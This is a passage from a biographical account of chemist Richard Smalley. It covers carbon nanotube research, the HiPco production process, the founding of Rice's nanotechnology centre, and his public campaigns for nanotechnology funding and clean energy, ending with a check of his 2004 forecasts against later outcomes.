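The tubes came out of the oven in bundles, which the group called ropes. The group and colleagues in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Strasbourg studied the ropes by electron microscopy and X-ray diffraction. Each rope held 100 to 500 tubes, packed in a regular triangular pattern with 1.7 nanometres between their centres. Some ropes were longer than a tenth of a millimetre. The tubes were very uniform, 1.38 nanometres wide with an uncertainty of 0.02.

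To measure resistance, the group pulled a single rope out of the tangled mat with a sticky platinum tip and ran a current along it. They measured the voltage between two larger nanotubes that touched the rope 5 to 10 thousandths of a millimetre apart. Because the current entered and left the rope elsewhere, the resistance of those contacts did not affect the reading. Three ropes had resistivities between 0.34 and 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ ohm-centimetres. *Metallic resistivity in crystalline ropes of single-wall carbon nanotubes* (Fischer and colleagues, 1997) gave the same range. The ropes were the most conductive carbon fibres then known.

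Copper's resistivity at room temperature is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ ohm-centimetres, so the ropes' resistivity was 20 to 60 times as high. Curl and colleagues put the ratio at about six hundred, which is probably a tenfold error. If anything, the measured values were too high, because the group used the upper limit for each rope's thickness and some of the resistance may have come from current crossing between tubes.

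The group argued that most of the tubes were (10,10) armchair tubes. Their width matched that structure, the ropes behaved like metals, and electron diffraction seemed to support this. Width alone could not identify the structure, since an (11,9) tube is just as wide but should be a semiconductor.

### One tube at a time

Cees Dekker's group at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands tested the theory on individual tubes from Rice. They spread the tubes on gold, cooled them to 4 K and examined them with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which moves a sharp metal tip just above a surface and measures the tiny current between them. The images showed the rows of hexagons, and the group used these to measure the wrapping angle to within about one degree. They then held the tip still over a tube and varied the voltage. The rate at which the current rises with voltage shows how many energy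 levels the tube has at each energy.

Wildöer and colleagues saw the atoms on more than 20 tubes, about four-fifths of those they tried. The chiral tubes fell into two groups. One group had a gap of about 0.5 to 0.6 eV, as predicted for semiconductors of that width, and the gap shrank as the tubes got wider. The other group, the metals, had an apparent gap of 1.7 to 2.0 eV. This was the distance between the next sets of energy levels, and a few levels were still available inside it. About 12 of 18 tubes were semiconductors, the two-thirds that theory predicts.

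The widths were accurate only to 0.1 nanometres, which was not enough to assign n and m to each tube with certainty. The experiment confirmed that there are two classes of tube and that the gap depends on width, but the Delft group could not check the rule of three tube by tube. Their results also counted against the Rice group's claim about armchair tubes, because they found a wide range of angles and very few armchairs, though they had looked only at single tubes and ignored the ropes. This meant that Smalley would have to find a way to get one kind of tube without the others, as well as make good tubes.

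### HiPco

Smalley also needed far more nanotubes. In the late 1990s a programme called Tubes@Rice supplied laser-grown tubes to other laboratories, and Smalley sent samples around the world. But the laser and arc methods produced only a few grams a day, one batch at a time. In 1998 Rice and NASA, which wanted lighter materials for spacecraft, began a five-year programme that included work on a continuous production process.

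Smalley's answer was HiPco, short for high-pressure carbon monoxide. Undergraduates helped to build the reactor. Bronikowski, Willis and colleagues (2001), in *Gas-phase production of carbon single-walled nanotubes from carbon monoxide*, describe how it worked:

1. Carbon monoxide bubbles through iron pentacarbonyl, a liquid whose molecules each hold one iron atom, and picks up some of its vapour.
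2. A cooled nozzle injects the mixture into the reactor at 30 to 50 times atmospheric pressure. Jets of carbon monoxide at about 1050 °C strike it from all sides and heat it almost at once.
3. The iron compound falls apart, and its iron atoms gather into tiny particles.
4. On the surface of a particle, two molecules of carbon monoxide react to give one atom of carbon and one molecule of carbon dioxide (CO + CO → C + CO₂). The carbon builds a tube.
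5. The gas carries the tubes to filters. Absorbers take out the carbon dioxide, and a compressor sends the remaining carbon monoxide round again.

Every carbon atom deposited produces one molecule of carbon dioxide, so the group could measure that gas to track production in real time. The speed of heating was critical. If the gas warmed too slowly, the iron particles would grow too big to start a tube and would just be coated with carbon, but if it warmed too fast, the smallest particles would evaporate. Adding iron helped up to a point, beyond which the extra atoms seemed to settle on particles that were already growing tubes and stop the growth early.

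In 2001 the reactor made 0.45 grams an hour. Its product was 97% carbon and 3% iron by number of atoms, or about one-eighth iron by weight. A later version made about a gram an hour, or a kilogram in some forty days, and could run for up to nine months. It filled a laboratory, and Curl and colleagues recall that its compressor shook that end of the building. By February 2003 NASA had received 500 grams. According to Rice News' *Rice lab overcomes supply issue in nanotube commercialization* (2003), all the single-walled tubes ever made had weighed less than a pound (454 grams) until a couple of years earlier. The going price was $500 a gram.

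In 2000 Smalley and Ken Smith, another Rice professor, started Carbon Nanotechnologies Inc. to make HiPco tubes on a larger scale, with an exclusive worldwide licence from Rice. The company built a two-storey reactor that was supposed to produce a hundred times as much as the Rice reactor but produced only ten times as much, about a quarter of a kilogram a day. That was enough for many laboratories but far short of the tonnes that some uses would need. Unidym, a Californian company, eventually bought the firm.

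### Light from nanotubes

HiPco tubes were a mixture of many types, and chemists needed a quick way to tell them apart. In 2001 Smalley invited Weisman's group to study how the tubes absorb and emit light. Earlier attempts had given blurred spectra because the tubes stick together in ropes and disturb one another.

O'Connell, Bachilo and colleagues (2002), in *Band Gap Fluorescence from Individual Single-Walled Carbon Nanotubes*, used detergent to separate bundled nanotubes. They mixed raw HiPco tubes into water with 1% sodium dodecyl sulfate, broke up the bundles with ultrasound for ten minutes, and spun the liquid for four hours at 122,000 times the force of gravity. A single tube coated in detergent is about as dense as water, while a coated bundle of seven tubes is about 20% denser and iron particles are denser still. The remaining bundles and the iron sank, and the group poured off the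 liquid above them, which contained mostly single tubes.

When a green laser lit the liquid, the tubes glowed in the near infrared, at wavelengths from 800 to 1,600 nanometres. Each emission peak matched an absorption peak almost exactly, as expected if electrons were falling straight back across the band gap. The tubes emitted about one photon for every thousand they absorbed. The glow nearly vanished when the tubes were in bundles, presumably because metallic tubes drained energy from the semiconducting ones beside them.

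The wavelengths depend on a tube's structure, so they differ from type to type. In *Structure-Assigned Emission and Absorption Spectra of Single-Walled Carbon Nanotubes*, Bachilo, Strano and colleagues distinguished more than thirty semiconducting types by comparing the light each absorbed with the light it emitted. Armchair tubes have no band gap and do not fluoresce, so chemists could use fluorescence to detect semiconducting tubes in a supposedly pure armchair sample. In 2002, before the work was published, Smalley spoke for a few minutes of his keynote lecture at a large nanotube conference and gave Weisman the rest of the time to present it.

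### The armchair quantum wire

Smalley wanted to use armchair nanotubes to make a cable, the "armchair quantum wire", that would carry electricity across continents. He outlined the plan in early 2002 with Wade Adams, a materials scientist who had just come to Rice from the Air Force. The project began in April 2005 with $11 million from NASA. Rice News' *Nanotech pioneer, Nobel laureate Richard Smalley dead at 62* (2005) quotes the goals he gave that May: a cable that would conduct ten times better than copper at one-sixth of the weight, be stronger than steel and not expand when heated. The 1996 ropes conducted 20 to 60 times worse than copper, so the cable would have to conduct 200 to 600 times better than they did.

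Curl and colleagues list three problems. The group had to grow only armchair tubes. It had to make them nearly ten millimetres long, because current passes much less easily from one tube to the next than along a single tube. The laser-grown tubes in Nikolaev, Thess and colleagues (1997), *Fullerene nanowires*, were more than 0.02 millimetres long, so the wire required tubes up to 500 times longer. Finally, the group had to line up the tubes and spin them into a cable.

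To solve the first problem, Smalley planned to use short pieces of armchair tube as seeds and grow each into a longer copy of itself. By his death in October 2005, he had shown that a tube could grow from a seed and keep its structure. Curl and two colleagues call this significant progress, though one of them, Adams, had led the search for the project's funding. Another group had grown tubes of about the required length in 2004, but from seeds of random types, many of which grew poorly or not at all. The third problem remained. A month after Smalley's death, Rice received the patent *Electrical conductors comprising single-wall carbon nanotubes* (2005), which covers conductors with from 10% to more than 90% armchair tubes.

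Robert Hauge, who wrote 114 nanotube papers with Smalley, was central to the effort to make armchair cables, and Rice continued this work until about 2018. In 2021 Curl and colleagues wrote that several laboratories elsewhere were still trying to make them, and that success would transform electricity transmission.

### A centre for nanotechnology

Smalley did this work at the Center for Nanoscale Science and Technology (CNST), which he had persuaded Rice to create. CNST took several years to set up, and accounts of its founding differ. In 1990 Rice started a graduate programme in applied physics under the Rice Quantum Institute, which Smalley had helped to found in 1979, and made him a professor of physics as well as chemistry. Mittleman (2012) writes in *Rice University and the Smalley Institute* that Smalley conceived CNST in 1993 and the university's governors approved it that year. Hafner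 dates it to 1996, with Smalley as founding director. Most likely, the governors approved CNST in 1993 and Smalley formally became director in 1996. Its building, Dell Butcher Hall, opened in 1997.

Rice spent $37 million on the building and $5 million on equipment, and created several new professorships. Curl and colleagues call CNST the first organized nanotechnology research centre in the world. Smalley later handed the directorship to Adams and said he would now be working for Adams. The university's president, Malcolm Gillis, was so taken with the subject that he dreamt of slaying demons with an indestructible nanotube sword and asked Smalley for one. When Gillis retired in 2004, the centre gave him a plastic broadsword coated with nanotubes.

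Rice's trustees renamed the centre the Richard E. Smalley Institute for Nanoscale Science and Technology on 14 December 2005, as *Rice U. Names Institute for Smalley* (2005) reported. By 2012 it had more than 150 faculty members from 14 departments. In 2015 Rice merged it with the Rice Quantum Institute to form the Smalley-Curl Institute, as Rice News announced in *New institute will expand on missions of Rice Quantum Institute, Smalley Institute* (2015). It now also covers quantum science and advanced materials, according to Williams's *Nanoscience Branches Out at Rice* (2024). The physicist Junichiro Kono has headed it since 2024.

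## What did Smalley argue for in public?

After Smalley won the Nobel Prize, he had an audience far beyond chemistry, and he used his new prominence to ask for public money. He first sought it for nanotechnology, the making of materials and devices a few billionths of a metre across. By 2003 he was also campaigning for energy research, because he had come to see providing cheap, clean energy as humanity's most important problem.

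### Money for nanotechnology

On 22 June 1999 Smalley testified about nanotechnology to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. He was having chemotherapy for non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, and used his treatment to argue for nanotechnology. "I sit before you today with very little hair on my head," he told the members, in an extract published by ABC-CLIO. The drugs were small, toxic molecules that killed hair cells along with cancer cells. The American Institute of Physics report *White House and Congress Show Support for Nanotechnology* (1999) quotes him calling them a "blunt tool". He predicted that within twenty years nanoscale drugs would attack only the cancer. In 2019 chemotherapy was still a standard treatment for many cancers, including non-Hodgkin's lymphoma.

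Smalley argued for government money on the grounds that a product might take 10 or 20 years to develop, so a private investor would be "a fool" to start a company at that stage. A year later, he started one himself, Carbon Nanotechnologies Inc., with Ken Smith.

The federal government was then spending about $230 million a year on the field. On 21 January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), a programme to coordinate research across six agencies. The White House's *President Clinton's Budget Makes Investments in National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000) gives the request for 2001 as $497 million, up 84% from $270 million the year before. About 70% of the new money would go to universities, so the programme Smalley had argued for would help laboratories like his own.

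His share of the credit is less clear. Hafner calls his testimony a key factor in the creation of the NNI, and Curl and colleagues write that he "spearheaded" the campaign. But the White House had named nanotechnology as one of eleven research priorities on 20 May 1999, a month before he testified. *Taking some initiative in D.C* (Karoub, 2005) describes Thomas Kalil, Clinton's adviser on technology and the economy, as a "linchpin" of the initiative. Smalley probably did more to win over Congress. After the 1999 hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Nick Smith, promised that those who had heard the witnesses would be "flag bearers" for the field.

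The NNI had no law of its own until 3 December 2003, when President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act. The House had passed its version by 405 votes to 19. According to AIP's *Presidents Signs Nanotechnology Bill* (2003), the Act authorized $3.68 billion over four years. An authorization only sets limits on spending, so Congress still had to approve the money separately. Curl and colleagues wrongly date the law to 2001 and say it provided about $6 billion. The Act also set up a coordination office with full-time staff, regular outside reviews and a centre to study nanotechnology's effects on society. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* puts total spending from 2001 to 2015 at about $20.9 billion.

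Curl and colleagues recall that Smalley was the only academic at the signing of the Nanotechnology Research and Development Act. He expected a five-minute photo opportunity, but Bush chatted with his guests for half an hour, and Smalley could not think of anything to say. The White House's fact sheet for the day, *President Bush Signs Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), listed one of Smalley's ideas, power lines woven from carbon nanotubes, among the possible benefits.

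### The dispute over molecular assemblers

While promoting nanotechnology, Smalley attacked the idea that had first made it famous, the molecular assembler. K. Eric Drexler had used the word "nanotechnology" in the mid-1980s for work with these proposed machines, which would build products by positioning reactive molecules. Some writers imagined tiny robots that could also copy themselves, and in April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in *Wired* of how people might abuse such technology. In September 2001, Smalley answered in the *Scientific American* article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* that the robots would never exist. He argued that a chemical reaction depends on all the atoms around the one that moves, so a robot would need many fingers to control it. The fingers, also made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into so small a space. They would also be too sticky, because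 an atom would bond to the finger that carried it and would not come off.

Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter that Smalley had misrepresented his work. His assemblers had no such fingers and would guide whole molecules into contact, much as enzymes and ribosomes (the protein-making machinery of cells) already do. A longer exchange between them appeared in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). In it, Smalley objected that enzymes work in water and cannot make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. He also feared that frightening stories about runaway robots would reduce public support for the field. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler helped to found, says Smalley was worried about government funding. Drexler was right that the finger objections applied to a machine he had not proposed, but the example of enzymes did not show that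 an assembler could work without water. Smalley's new position was also hard to reconcile with how he had promoted the field. In 1999 he had told Congress that people would soon "build things that work on the smallest possible length scales, atom by atom" (Rice University, *Rice remembers Nobel laureate Richard Smalley*, 2005).

### Why energy came first

Smalley's energy campaign grew out of his conversation with Wade Adams in early 2002, when they planned the armchair quantum wire, Smalley's proposed nanotube power cable. Smalley recalled how Sputnik had drawn him into science and thought young people needed a similar jolt. From then on, whenever young people were in the audience, he told them, "Be a scientist or an engineer and save the world!"

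He and Adams also ranked humanity's ten greatest problems for the next fifty years. Energy came first, followed by water, food, the environment, poverty, terrorism and war, disease, education, democracy and population.

Smalley put energy first because he thought it would help to solve the other nine problems. The world has plenty of water, for example, but most of it is salty and far from where people need it. Cheap energy would let people remove the salt and pump the water thousands of miles. With enough water and energy, people could also grow more food, since it takes energy to make fertilizer, till the soil and harvest crops. He noted that birth rates usually fall as countries develop, and expected the world's population to level off at about 10 billion.

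The argument is strongest for water and food, where he could explain each step. It is weaker for democracy and war, since countries rich in energy can be undemocratic or fight each other. Smalley said that his audiences always agreed, after some discussion, that energy belonged at the top. Their agreement is weak support for his ranking, because they had come to hear him talk about energy.

To find out what might work, he organized a series of workshops with Rice's Baker Institute for Public Policy. The first, in May 2003, brought together specialists in oil, gas, nuclear power, solar energy, hydrogen and the electricity grid. In *Our Energy Challenge*, a lecture for the institute, Smalley said he had watched the recordings five times and was still learning from them. A second workshop, in October 2004, dealt with solar energy.

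On 27 April 2004 Smalley took his proposal to the US Senate. *Electricity Generation* (2004), the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' record of the hearing, includes his plan for a research programme paid for by a charge of five cents on every gallon of petrol, diesel, fuel oil and jet fuel. The charge would raise $10 billion a year, and would double after five years. "Give a nickel. Save the world," he concluded. The chairman, Pete Domenici, replied, "We do not have the nickel", and offered instead to introduce a bill to double the budgets of the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy over ten years.

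### The Terawatt Challenge

Smalley made the case most fully in a talk in Boston on 2 December 2004. At the Oval Office signing a year earlier, Bush had pointed out a painting called *A Charge to Keep*. Smalley borrowed the title for three tasks he wanted the president to take on: inspiring a new generation of scientists, replacing oil and gas, and dealing with global warming.

He called the energy part the Terawatt Challenge. The world was using energy at an average rate of 14.5 terawatts (trillion watts), which he compared to burning 220 million barrels of oil a day. Solar, wind and geothermal power together supplied about 0.5% of that energy. By 2050 the world would need at least twice as much energy, and about 60 terawatts to give 10 billion people the standard of living of rich countries.

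To show how hard this was, he imagined opening a new carbon-free power plant of one gigawatt (a billion watts) every day for 27 years. The 9,855 plants would total 9.855 terawatts, close to the 10 he stated. He pointed out that adding this to the 14 terawatts already in use would still give less than half of 60.

That comparison was too pessimistic because it mixed electricity with the heat in fuel. His 60 terawatts counted the energy in fuel, and a power station turns only about a third of that into electricity. By his own figures, 20 terawatts of electricity, or two kilowatts per person, would do the same work. The new plants would replace about 30 terawatts of fuel, not 10, and the total would be nearly three-quarters of what he wanted.

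He expected most of the new energy to come from the sun. He said that people in Houston, who preferred to measure energy in barrels of oil, smiled when anyone mentioned solar power. He told them that the sun was a nuclear reactor that had been tested for more than four billion years, and that it delivered 165,000 terawatts to the Earth. He showed a map by Nate Lewis of the California Institute of Technology with six squares in sunny parts of the world, each 100 kilometres on a side. Solar panels that were 10% efficient would supposedly produce 3.3 terawatts of electricity in each square, or about 20 terawatts in all.

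The squares are far too small. A very sunny place receives about 250 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night and the seasons. A square with sides of 100 kilometres has an area of 10 billion square metres, so it would produce

0.10 × 250 × 10,000,000,000 = 250 billion watts, or 0.25 terawatts

The six squares together would produce 1.5 terawatts. Even panels that turned all the sunlight into electricity would produce only 2.5 terawatts per square, or 15 in total, which is short of the 20-terawatt target. To reach the target at 10% efficiency, each square would need sides of about 365 kilometres. Together the squares would cover 800,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Turkey, or about half a percent of the Earth's land. Smalley's main point, that there is more than enough sunlight, still holds, but the building work would be 13 times as large.

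### Electricity as the new oil

Sunlight alone would not replace oil, because oil is also easy to store and move. Shipping oil across an ocean adds less than 10% to the price of petrol. Smalley wanted electricity to become the main way of moving energy, on a grid running from the Arctic to Panama. Two parts of this grid did not yet exist.

Smalley argued for a power line that could carry 100 gigawatts for thousands of miles at a cost of a few cents per kilowatt-hour. Existing lines could cover 1,500 miles with fairly low losses but carried only about one gigawatt. He hoped to make the new lines from armchair nanotubes. Solar farms in New Mexico could then supply New England, and nuclear plants could stand far from towns. His favourite site for the nuclear plants was Hanford in Washington State. In *Our Energy Challenge* he suggested putting them behind military fences so that nobody could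 use them to make weapons.

The other missing part was storage. Smalley wanted each of about 100 million homes and businesses to have a unit that held 100 kilowatt-hours. It would charge when electricity was cheap and run the building when there was too little sun or wind. Without storage, he thought, solar and wind could supply no more than 10–20% of the grid's power. He described 100 kilowatt-hours as a day's supply for a house, but an average American home uses only about 30 a day. The figure makes more sense as an average that includes businesses, because 100 million units would hold 10 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly what the United States uses in a day.

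He preferred small units because there were many ways to build them, including flow batteries, flywheels and fuel cells. For large plants he saw few options beyond pumping water uphill or compressing air in caverns. He also thought small units would improve faster. A customer who chose badly could buy a better one in about five years, as people did with computers, whereas a power company had to keep what it built for decades.

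Smalley called the hydrogen economy a distraction, because hydrogen is a way of storing and moving energy, not a source of it, and electricity moves energy better. But he saw hydrogen and plug-in hybrids as the only clean options for cars and lorries.

He also doubted that the world could go on burning coal and bury the carbon dioxide. The gas stays in the air for more than a century, so he wanted much less than 1% of it to leak out each year, and *Our Energy Challenge* sets the limit at 0.1%. A store that leaks 1% a year loses 63% of its contents in a century, while one that leaks 0.1% loses about 10%. Nobody knew how to guarantee such low leakage all over the world, and burying the gas earned no money. Smalley spoke of storing tens of billions of tons of carbon a year, but he probably meant carbon dioxide. At the Senate hearing, the physicist Ernest Moniz put the world's annual emissions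 at about 6.5 billion tonnes of carbon, which is equivalent to 24 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

### The forecasts twenty years on

Smalley thought the world had one decade, or at most two, to find a way to produce clean energy cheaply on this scale, and both decades have now passed.

| | What Smalley said in 2004 | Around 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| World oil output | Would peak within the decade, perhaps in 2005 | More than 100 million barrels a day, up from just over 80 million in 2004 |
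| Cost of solar electricity | 20–50 cents per kilowatt-hour; it had to fall to a few cents | About 4 cents on average from new large solar farms, without storage |
| Amount of solar power | Solar, wind and geothermal together supplied about 0.07 terawatts | More than 2 terawatts of solar panels, producing about 0.3 terawatts on average |
| Storage for a building | 100 kilowatt-hours cost over $10,000; nanotechnology might cut this to under $1,000 | A typical home battery holds 10–15 kilowatt-hours and often costs $10,000 or more to install in the US |

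He was wrong about oil, mainly because American companies learned to extract it from shale. In 2018 US output passed its 1970 peak, which he had assumed was final.

Solar power reached Smalley's price within the time he allowed. He had told the Senate that current technology could not do the job and that the world needed revolutionary breakthroughs, but most of the fall in price came from making ordinary silicon panels in ever larger factories. In 2024 the world installed about 600 gigawatts of panels, or 1.6 gigawatts a day. Allowing for night and cloud, solar power alone added the equivalent of about a quarter of Smalley's imaginary gigawatt plant each day.

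Batteries have shrunk as he hoped, and a large electric car now carries about 100 kilowatt-hours under its floor. But storing that much at home still costs tens of thousands of dollars. Power companies have put most of their grid batteries in large installations, where he had seen few options. The limit of 10–20% did not hold either. Denmark now gets more than half its electricity from wind with very little home storage, partly because it can trade power with its neighbours.

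### Death and tributes

Smalley worked so energetically through his illness that his colleagues came to think of him as invincible. His health failed quickly in the autumn of 2005. Adams visited him in hospital a few days before he died and found him in good spirits and eager to hear about plans for the third energy workshop. Smalley died in Houston on 28 October 2005, aged 62.

On 2 November the US Senate passed a resolution in his honour, calling him the "Father of Nanotechnology" (Congressional Record, 2005). This is too generous, since, as SPIE notes, Richard Feynman proposed the idea in 1959, Norio Taniguchi coined the word in 1974, and Drexler developed his own version in the 1980s. The senators also quoted a description that fits the record better, from Neal Lane, who was Clinton's science adviser when the NNI began. Lane called Smalley "a real civic scientist" who used his knowledge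 and fame to benefit society.

The third workshop, on storage and the grid, opened at Rice on 15 November. Smalley had helped plan it, and the organizers dedicated it to him.
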